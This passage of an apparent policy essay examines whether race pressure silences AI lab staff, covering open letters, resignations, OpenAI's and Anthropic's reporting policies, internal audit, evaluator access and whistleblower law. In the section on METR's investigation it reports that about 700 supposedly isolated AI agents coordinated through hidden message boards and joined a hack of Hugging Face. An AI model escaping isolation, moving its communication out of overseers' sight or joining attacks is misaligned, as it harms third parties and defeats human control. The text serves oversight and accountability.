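| Flaws that testers reported | 14 | 6 |
| Reports that managers acted on | 7 | 3 |

The number of reports fell from 14 to 6 for two reasons. Testers found 60 percent of the flaws, down from 80 percent, which points to weaker testing. They also stayed silent about more of the flaws they found, reporting only half of them, down from 88 percent. Managers acted on half of the reports in both months, so they were no more likely than before to overrule a concern.

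Even comparing the months before and after a rival's launch could mislead. In Chile, pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the new competitor opened, because firms knew it was coming. AI companies also hear rumours of each other's launches, which are now so frequent that there may be no ordinary month to compare with. Companies that already face many rivals may hardly react to one more launch, just as New York's garages hardly reacted to one more neighbour, so finding no change wouldn't show that competition is harmless. It might be better to compare teams, as in protein science. If staff who test a model that the company never plans to sell report many more flaws than staff who test its next product, and the two groups have similar managers and secrecy rules, then launch pressure is probably responsible. To show that the rival matters and not just the launch date, the researcher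 would also have to show that the gap narrows when the rival falls behind.

No outsider has such records. A log of concerns would list the weaknesses in a developer's unreleased models, and so would help competitors, hackers and anyone planning to sue. No law requires a company to publish one, and its lawyers may prefer that staff not write one. The quarterly summary of anonymous reports that goes to Anthropic's board contains only a small part of what a researcher would need. AIWI's surveys reach employees directly, but a survey taken once can't show what changes when a rival launches. Congress obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, along with information from whistleblowers, but only after the second crash.

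## Open letters and resignations

In 2026, more than 1,300 AI staff signed a letter about the pace of AI development, and several researchers resigned with public warnings. There would be far fewer public statements like these if competition simply kept staff quiet, but outsiders can't count the concerns that staff raise inside their companies.

### Speaking together

In the earlier example with a close rival, Ana valued speaking up at 6 and her expected loss at 20, so she kept quiet about the log. Suppose nine colleagues are willing to complain with her. The company can hardly dismiss ten testers just before a launch, so she puts her own chance of dismissal at 1 percent, and her expected loss falls to 1. She thinks ten people would have a 50 percent chance of winning a delay and nine would have 45 percent. Her signature adds 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.05 × 40 = 2 to her. She signs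 because this is more than her expected loss.

Ana contributes 5 points as one of ten signatories, compared with 15 alone, and would contribute almost nothing as one of a thousand. Joining makes sense only because her risk falls even faster than her contribution. Whoever signs first doesn't yet have the protection of other signatories, so it helps if organisers collect names privately and publish them together.

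A group can also help its members settle doubts. Suppose Ana thinks there is an even chance that the fault is serious. If a colleague who is right 80 percent of the time runs her own tests and concludes that it is, Ana should be 80 percent sure. If a second, equally reliable colleague also runs her own tests and reaches the same conclusion, Ana should be 94 percent sure. But if the second colleague simply trusted the first, her agreement adds no evidence, and many of the people who sign a long letter may have done the same.

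Some organisers of open letters have explicitly aimed to reassure people that others share their concerns. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and technology leaders signed a short statement about the risk of extinction from AI. According to its preamble, reproduced in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that people who worry know that others worry too, and know that those others also know it.

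Retaliation is also harder when many employees raise the same concern. Astral Codex Ten points out that an employee who complains internally and later tips off a reporter is easy to identify, because the company can guess that both are the same person. If forty people have made the same complaint, the company can't easily guess which of them spoke to the reporter. American labour law also forbids companies from dismissing people just for organising with colleagues, even if only two people are involved. It protects strikes over working conditions, but human extinction probably doesn't count as one, since it would be no worse for AI workers than for everyone else. The automation of researchers' own jobs is more likely to count.

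### Two letters

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and 11 other current or former employees of AI companies asked the companies to:

- stop using contracts or vested equity to prevent criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- let staff raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
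- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" did so anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company who gave his name. The signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", but they didn't mention rivals.

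OpenAI pointed to an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee whose members included Altman, according to The Decoder. The hotline met part of the second request, but the signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns with people outside the company. Kokotajlo had already raised his concerns internally. He told The New York Times that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but very little changed (Sherry, *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*).

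Some readers wanted the letter to describe the dangers. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, from a research centre at Northwestern University, complained that the signatories seemed more worried about a piece of paper they had signed than about AI. The signatories would reply that confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more. An employee bound by such an agreement and one with nothing specific to report would both write a letter without details, so the text can't show which kind of employee the signatories were.

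*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They described the obstacle as "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone.

| | *A Right to Warn* | *Pacing the Frontier* |
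|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 13 | 1,134 at launch, 1,324 later |
| Anonymous | 6 | None of the 20 listed first |
| Chief executives and chief scientists | None named | Several, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI |
| Who would have to act | The signatories' own employers | The American government |

The later count comes from Willison. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the 2026 letter. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Meta declined CNN's request for comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

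The 2024 signatories were asking their employers to give up power over them, weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements came to light. Nobody had to defy an employer to sign in 2026, so the table doesn't show that staff had become braver by then.

### A letter the boss has signed

Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the 2026 letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee takes little risk by making a request that her company helped draft, particularly when it would also bind the company's rivals.

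The letter's wording also made it easy to agree with, which thezvi admires in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The organisers asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause, and did not spell out the worst dangers, so even people who doubted that AI could cause extinction could sign. The letter did not oblige any company to change its plans. According to Nolan, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, a month after the letter came out.

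Executives can benefit from blaming competition, because it makes their company's speed look like someone else's fault. Their signatures on open letters are good evidence that they feel pressure from rivals, or want people to think they do, but much weaker evidence that they would slow down without that pressure.

Some signatories, however, held stronger views than the letter's mild text expressed. Marks, the Anthropic team leader who backed Coxon, signed the letter and later wrote that the wish to slow down had motivated it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment beside his signature that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it. Shantanu Jain, also of OpenAI, wrote that companies and countries gain by pushing "the accelerator all the way down" even if humanity doesn't, according to The Indian Express. Because these signatories publicly went well beyond the text, the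 letter was more than a company statement with a thousand signatures.

A missing signature is poor evidence that someone was afraid to sign. thezvi relays a count by the researcher Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures on the evening of the launch by each company's headcount on LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind. Staff may be following their employers, since Anthropic's chief executive signed and Google gave no endorsement, but the order fits equally well with Anthropic hiring more people who worry about AI. About nine in ten of Anthropic's staff had not signed, and few of them can have been afraid to, since their chief executive had. They may have disagreed, not cared enough, or not heard about the letter yet.

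Some people also suspect that the warnings are advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction can promote the technology by making it seem powerful. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many of the leaders giving these warnings did so before they had companies to promote. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more. The companies therefore probably didn't invent the fear, although they could still profit from sincere warnings.

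### Letters that employers did not want

Signing something that their own company opposes is a harder test of whether staff can speak freely. Andrias reports in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive in April 2026 to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* that Meta employees began a petition in May against the company's collection of data from their computers to train AI, and that over 1,600 had signed by mid-June. A Meta worker organising a union in London would speak to Bansal only anonymously, for fear of reprisal.

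Staff at AI companies will openly oppose their employers in large numbers, at least over military work and their own privacy. Neither campaign asked a company to hold back a model while rivals released theirs, the kind of request the critics say competition discourages.

The Google campaign suggests how competition can weaken a group of protesting staff. In 2018 Google's staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew the contract. In 2026 Google made the classified deal anyway. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports that SpaceX, OpenAI, Microsoft and others reached such agreements too. The argument that a rival will do the work anyway was therefore accurate in this case, and Google would have lost business by refusing without keeping AI out of classified work. Nobody has shown that this decided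 the matter.

Staff at DeepMind in Britain then voted to unionise, which Lovely calls a first for a frontier AI company. A union can keep pressing after an employer refuses a request, while people who sign an open letter often have no plan for a refusal.

### What people say when they leave

Employees who resign can speak more freely because they have no job left to lose and don't need permission to talk to reporters. But an employee who resigned over a launch decision could no longer take part in safety committee meetings or see test results. Within months, the company would be selling models the employee had never worked on, so their public criticism would become less accurate over time.

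Companies can adapt to losing their critics. In 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern in which executives lose interest in a safety or ethics team, commercial incentives take over, and some team members speak out. The company then breaks up the team and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility.

Four departures in 2026 drew wide attention, and the people who left did not all blame competition.

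Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, and that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not specify in that passage whether the pressures came from rivals, customers, a manager or another source. He planned to write and to study poetry, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*.

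**Zoë Hitzig**, a researcher at OpenAI, left the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She expected the first advertisements to follow the company's rules but thought that later ones might not, because it was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, DT Next's reprint of her essay, compares this with how Facebook's promises about privacy eroded. A monopoly that sold advertisements would face the same incentives. Competition had more to do with how a rival used the issue. Anthropic had just attacked OpenAI's advertising plans in a Super Bowl commercial, and competitors have a reason to publicise each other's faults, at least the ones they don't share.

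David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. KPRC AM 950's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) describes his complaint as about culture and standards. He thought AI companies' safety controls kept failing and that the companies should be as careful as nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. It had also recently delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety standards.

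Jacob Coxon focused on competition when he explained why he left Anthropic on September 8. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he predicted that it would have to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had been there only four months, so he may not have seen much, though he had also worked at OpenAI. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which staff used to justify pressing on. If he is right, fear of rivals causes some harm even when people overestimate the threat.

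Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gained nothing by making the company's technology sound powerful. But he still held shares in OpenAI.

### The colleagues who agreed

Coxon's resignation was unusual because current Anthropic employees publicly supported him, though they did not all support the same claim. Marks agreed with him about the race. According to TheWrap, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, but he also wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best" and that the risk from present models is low. He agreed with Coxon about the danger but only partly with his charge that the company was behaving irresponsibly. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

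*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei also published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. The chief executive had heard the warning and accepted most of it, so the problem was no longer silence, and Coxon's side was, in the terms used earlier, overruled.

The response to Coxon's departure also shows that leaving can help others to speak, because they are no longer alone in raising concerns. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that week that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all", according to The Irish Times.

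Staff had begun organising before he left. Nine people told The New York Times (in a report carried by The Irish Times) that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had gathered after the Hugging Face attack to discuss what to do. In September they were talking in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. One group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the group, asked people thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage by staying.

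A group like this could offer the advantages of both a letter and staying at the company, since its members still see the models and can raise a complaint again after managers reject it. A company may also tolerate the group more easily while its demands stay general. OpenAI accepted hundreds of signatures on a letter about pacing, but in October it dismissed three researchers after an inquiry into a leak about one of its own designs.

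### The people nobody hears from

Open letters and public resignations come only from people who decided to speak, so they don't show how many employees are worried. If ten researchers resign with a warning, the total number who were worried could be twelve or a thousand. Those who speak may be more alarmed than their colleagues, which would make concern in the industry look greater than it is. They may also be more secure, in which case the public doesn't hear from the most intimidated employees.

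The attention a warning receives is no better guide to its credibility. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which made a similar complaint, drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's drew about 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes the difference partly to growing public hostility to data centres and partly to what economists call a cascade, in which people come to believe a claim because they keep seeing it repeated. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more credible than Leike or Sharma.

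The group-chat messages among Anthropic's staff after Coxon resigned suggest that public statements had understated what many of them thought. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, told The New York Times that people had long been afraid of seeming too alarmist or extreme. A researcher could have this fear about their reputation even at a company without rivals.

Neither letter mentions a particular model or a failed test. An open letter suits a fear that thousands of people share, such as the fear that development is moving too fast. But Ana can't find a thousand colleagues to confirm what she knows about a log, because perhaps five people know it. If she published it, her managers would need to question only those five to find the source.

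## Safeguards a company sets up for itself

An employee who can't safely publish a warning needs somewhere else to take it. Her company can offer her a hotline, an audit team or an outside evaluator who works on site, but it can withdraw any of them. In the earlier example with a close rival, Ana put the value of speaking up at 6 and the expected harm to herself at 20. To change her mind, a safeguard has to make speaking up much safer, much more likely to work, or some of both.

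### OpenAI's reporting policy

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, a few months after the row over its exit agreements. In January 2026 it replaced that three-page policy with the thirteen-page Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026). The new policy lets staff, interns and contractors report misconduct, which is mostly a breach of the law or of company rules, and "AI Safety Concerns", which means any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Ana's log clearly qualifies as a safety concern, so she doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule.

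OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion with colleagues, but they can take them to the Compliance team at any time, by name or through an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line. Its policy also advises staff who have lost an argument to ask whether their colleagues decided in good faith and after real debate, because "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is true, but an employee who already doubts her own judgment may take it as a hint to drop the matter.

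OpenAI's policy also allows staff to go to any government authority without telling the company, but it does not list journalists or outside safety researchers as permitted recipients. It classes unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. OpenAI cited the use of Signal among its reasons for dismissing three safety researchers that autumn, so the document containing the promise to protect staff also contains a rule that the company might use against them.

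OpenAI's compliance team can reply to anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line without learning their names, and OpenAI says it can't access the metadata that would identify them. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) also forbade staff to try to identify anonymous reporters, but the main text of the new version doesn't include this ban.

The hotline reduces the risk of speaking up more when more people could have made the report. Suppose five people know about the log, and Ana's managers would punish whoever reported it but can only guess which of the five it was. Her chance of dismissal falls from 20 percent to 4 percent, and her expected loss from 20 to 4. That is less than her expected gain of 6 from speaking, so she uses the hotline. But if she stays anonymous, she can't go through her test results with the committee. If this cuts her chance of success from 15 percent to 8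 percent, her expected gain falls to 0.08 × 40 = 3.2, which is less than her expected loss of 4, so she keeps quiet.

OpenAI prohibits any retaliation for a good-faith report, including subtle forms such as isolating someone. The ban does not cover "honest feedback or performance management". Some exception like this is unavoidable, since without one nobody who had complained could get a bad review. But the exception covers the sort of indirect consequence that one of AIWI's survey respondents expected.

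When OpenAI receives a report of misconduct, it acknowledges the report within two business days, has an investigator interview the people involved, and normally gives an update within 30 days. Safety concerns go through a review, which it says is not a formal investigation. In that review, the compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If not, the team can escalate the concern to senior leaders, the company's safety advisory group or the board's safety committee.

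Like any hotline, this could help Ana but not Ben. The right people have already heard his evidence, so Compliance can find that everything went as it should and close his case. It could reach the same finding even if competition had made the committee more willing to launch.

Another problem is that the policy sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern. Even the 30 days it allows for reviewing misconduct is longer than the week or two that outside evaluators often get with a model before its release.

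In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI found no right of appeal, no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, and nothing that made the promise against retaliation legally binding beyond what statutes already require. It still called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer.

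### What the other developers publish

Anthropic published a policy a little over a year after OpenAI published its first, and no scandal prompted it. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, Anthropic says other misconduct is covered by other policies, which it had not published. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company, NAVEX, and the channel also seems to be open to research partners and evaluators.

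So Ana could report the log under OpenAI's policy because it worried her, while under Anthropic's published policy she would need to connect it to something the framework requires. If she can, Anthropic's approach has an advantage for her, because it is much easier to tell whether the company has broken a written commitment than whether the right people made a decision. But the framework now requires less than it did, particularly when a careless rival is close, so staff can report fewer concerns under the policy.

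| Company | Published by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Policy on misconduct and AI safety concerns |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework |
| Google DeepMind | None |
| Meta | None |
| xAI | None |

xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it keeps its policy private because the policy applies only to its own employees. That is true of nearly every such policy, including those that other companies publish. Meta and Google's parent company didn't answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs. Koch, AIWI's founder, told the newsletter that one AI company, which he declined to name, had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication.

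Competition is a poor reason for a company to keep its procedure for raising safety concerns secret. A rival would learn nothing about how to build a model from reading whom staff should contact and how long a reply takes.

AIWI rates companies on how open they are about their reporting systems. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received and how many of the people who made them have since left. Before Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI was at Level 1, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral were at Level 0, and no company had reached Level 2.

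AIWI stresses that these ratings measure openness, not quality. A company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show it treats whistleblowers badly. But without such figures, outsiders have very little basis for scoring a company's "speak-up culture", and employees have little basis for their own estimates of p and C. Companies in other industries do publish them. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies that AIWI cites, 54 percent released statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

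A George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies found that those with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This doesn't prove that hotlines prevent trouble, because well-run companies may attract reports and avoid fines for the same reasons. But it suggests that having very few reports is not a good sign for an AI developer.

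### When the company's lawyers take the complaint

OpenAI's first policy ran its reporting channels through the legal department, which would also have to defend the company if the employee later sued. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, advises people to avoid such channels. Company lawyers owe their duty to the company and don't have to pass a complaint on to the government. If Ana describes the log to one of them and later sues over losing her job, she may have helped the company prepare its defense. The company might also claim that its lawyers' discussions of her report are privileged, which would let it keep them out of court.

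The lawyers' duty to the company can sometimes help an employee who raises a safety concern. A written warning that managers ignored would badly hurt the company in a lawsuit, so a good lawyer may press managers to address it before the launch. This works best when the company could be liable for the harm and the lawyer fears a lawsuit more than losing the lead to a competitor.

In 2026 OpenAI put its Compliance team in charge of coordinating reports. AIWI considers this an improvement but can't tell how independent the team is. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the policy that its Legal and Security teams still handle some reports of violations. Security also questioned the three researchers in the leak inquiry, and a nervous employee may not distinguish between its two jobs.

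AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues that people who reported internally account for over 90 percent of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share alone doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally. If nine in ten people who report do so internally, they would make up nine in ten of the cases even if both routes were equally risky.

### An audit team that reports to the board

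Banks and most listed companies already have people whose job is to check on management for the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes the same for AI developers. In the standard arrangement, the teams that build a product have the main responsibility for its risks, and specialists in areas such as security and compliance both support and challenge them. Internal audit is separate from both groups, does not work on the product, and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

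Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power. A research lead wants to release the model and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. She goes to the company's internal auditors, who report the case to the board, which raises it with management. The auditors can also advise her on how to protect herself. Because they work for the company, she can give them the technical details without revealing anything to a rival, which would otherwise be the hardest problem in reporting a concern that involves confidential information.

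It would also shorten the route from testers to the board. If the tester, her manager and the safety committee each pass on three concerns in five, as in the earlier example, only 22 percent reach the board (0.6³). If testers still pass on three in five, but to auditors who have no launch to protect and pass on 95 percent of what they hear, 57 percent reach the board (0.6 × 0.95).

Auditors don't have to wait for a complaint. Schuett proposes that they attend meetings, interview staff, read documents and ask why the company tests for some abilities and not others. This might catch a missing test that no employee has noticed, which no one could therefore report to a hotline.

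Schuett acknowledges several limits. Managers find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and if that led the auditors to relay only three in five concerns as well, the 57 percent would drop to 36. Few people know both auditing and AI, and audits take time. Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods OpenAI used to assess GPT-4, which could have delayed its release by weeks or months. A company in a close race would be tempted to rush the auditors.

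He replies that a rushed release can be expensive too, since Google's parent lost about $100 billion in market value after Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example may persuade a company to check its demonstrations, but it gives less reason to check for dangers that would take longer to appear. The board that receives the auditors' report can also still decide that falling behind would be worse than rushing.

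### Six days inside OpenAI

An outside evaluator can tell the public what it finds, which neither a hotline nor an auditor can do. At first, evaluators had little power to do so. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to disclose its findings, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release.

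METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on the danger from automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, the company had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. The review came out more than two months after the report, so criticism like this is more likely to make a company careful next time than to delay a launch.

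The fullest test of evaluators came after the Hugging Face attack. On July 29, eight days after disclosing the attack, OpenAI agreed to let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

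The visit was meant to last two days. In their first draft, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had selected the data, and the company invited them back to clear these up. In their second draft, they noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them much more. They spent six days on the premises in total and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, up from about 285. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

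The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't always catch quickly. Agents running the same model had taken part in the incident. OpenAI had locked away the unreleased model that did most of the hacking, so the investigators couldn't run it.

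OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They were free to say whether OpenAI had cut anything important, and said it had not, apart from the cuts the report pointed out. The report appeared on August 26, four weeks after the agreement.

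The two sides had agreed on seven questions, all about the agents, their instructions and the test they were taking. The scope excluded how OpenAI investigated the incident and what it planned to change. So although this was the best outside inquiry yet into an AI incident, the investigators had no mandate to ask why staff who saw warning signs in May and June didn't stop the tests, or whether anyone had wanted to.

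Even so, several of the researchers told the investigators that these models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, well before the period under investigation, and METR put this in a footnote. The researchers weren't exposing a secret, because OpenAI had already said something similar at a security conference. But their comments show how easily a conversation with staff can go beyond the questions a company has approved.

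Outside evaluators have no launch date to meet, but they also face pressure because they depend on developers for access. METR wrote that it was aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

### Employee-like access

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed bringing evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on September 12. This lends some support to Amodei's "Race to the Top", since a rival copied a safety promise within days.

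Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published a letter opposing such commercial ties. An evaluator that earns money selling a company's models has a reason to want the next one released on time.

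METR followed on October 15. Six of its staff received company laptops, office space and access to much the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing a risk report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

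OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators came a month later, and thezvi argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. METR will study misaligned behaviour in a single large training run. Transluce has six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that the company uses only internally. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research has four months for its work, though it had argued eight days earlier, in a post on testing for scheming, that evaluators need "persistent, deep access". None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

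Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, says that in his last week at OpenAI he watched evaluators bargain with the company over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised access, and nobody had a good answer.

The fullest terms at each company compare like this:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
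|---|---|---|
| Staff inside | Six | Six |
| What they can see | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What they can't see | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Slack, among other things |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI first if the person isn't on an approved list |
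| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI has described its agreements as a first phase, and the company expects longer arrangements to follow, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The companies also have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

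### What staff may tell an evaluator

An evaluator working inside the company could change every term in Ana's decision. The evaluator's schedule doesn't depend on the launch, and the evaluator can publish if managers do nothing, so p rises. If everyone talks to the evaluators, doing so doesn't single Ana out, so C falls. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It can't pass one company's secrets to the other, but it is in a better position than Ana to judge whether the rival's model has the same fault. She discounted the harm because she guessed that it did.

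Suppose the evaluator doubles her chance of success to 30 percent. Speaking is then worth 0.3 × 40 = 12, even with a close rival. If talking to evaluators is a normal part of her job and carries a 5 percent chance of dismissal, she speaks. If the evaluator is just as skilled and independent, but she isn't on the approved list and the evaluator has to tell her company before they can talk properly, her chance of dismissal goes back to 20 percent and she stays silent.

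Anthropic's instruction to staff (reported in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch) is much closer to the arrangement in which she speaks. METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. At OpenAI, people will remember that Korbak says he lost his job over how he communicated with METR, whatever the company's real reasons were.

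Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. A fair reason for the restriction is that an employee can be mistaken or have a grudge.

Under these terms, evaluators can check a model much better than they can check whether a company listens to its staff. The rule hardly matters for the log, because once Ana has told Apollo where to look, Apollo can run 200 trials itself and publish the result. The rule matters a great deal for what happened to Ben, because if he says that the committee heard his evidence and launched anyway, or that a manager took his finding out of the safety report, Apollo can't confirm it by experiment. It would need minutes or messages, and it has no access to Slack.

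Anthropic's exclusions leave a similar gap. If an employee takes a concern to the legal department, the file may become privileged, and METR then couldn't see it. Because model architecture is also excluded, a tester at Anthropic can't fully explain to METR a danger that comes from the model's design.

The six METR researchers on site at Anthropic also can't listen to everyone. The company has about 5,300 employees, nearly 900 for each researcher, and the researchers are there mainly to assess models. An employee who approaches them is relying on access that Anthropic granted voluntarily and could narrow when it negotiates the next agreement.

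## Whistleblower law and rewards

A company can't withdraw legal protections for whistleblowers the way it can close a hotline or end an evaluator's access. But legislators wrote most whistleblower law with crime and fraud in mind. It protects people who report that someone has broken a law, but many of the dangers that worry AI staff don't involve lawbreaking.

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with an invented case. A developer under intense pressure to match its rivals trains a new model, and a routine test shows that users can trick it into carrying out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency, and the company fires her. In 2025, Bullock and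 Arnold doubted that she would have any legal recourse, because it was unclear whether the company had broken the law.

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if it is legal, but that private-sector staff are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Some industries have exceptions, such as one that protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions, but Congress has not yet made one for AI.

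### The laws side by side

California has since passed a law for AI staff, the European Union has extended an older directive to cover its AI Act, and Congress is considering a bill. The table compares these with the general laws of California and New York, which apply to every industry.

| | California, general law | California, SB 53 | New York, general law | EU directive, for the AI Act | Proposed federal bill |
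|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, contractors | Current and former staff, contractors, shareholders, and relatives who work in the same field | Current and former employees, contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of law | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Breaches of the Act | Breaches of federal law on AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security weaknesses |
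| To whom | Government, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Normally the employer first, then a public body | Employer or authorities; the public in some cases | Government or the employer |
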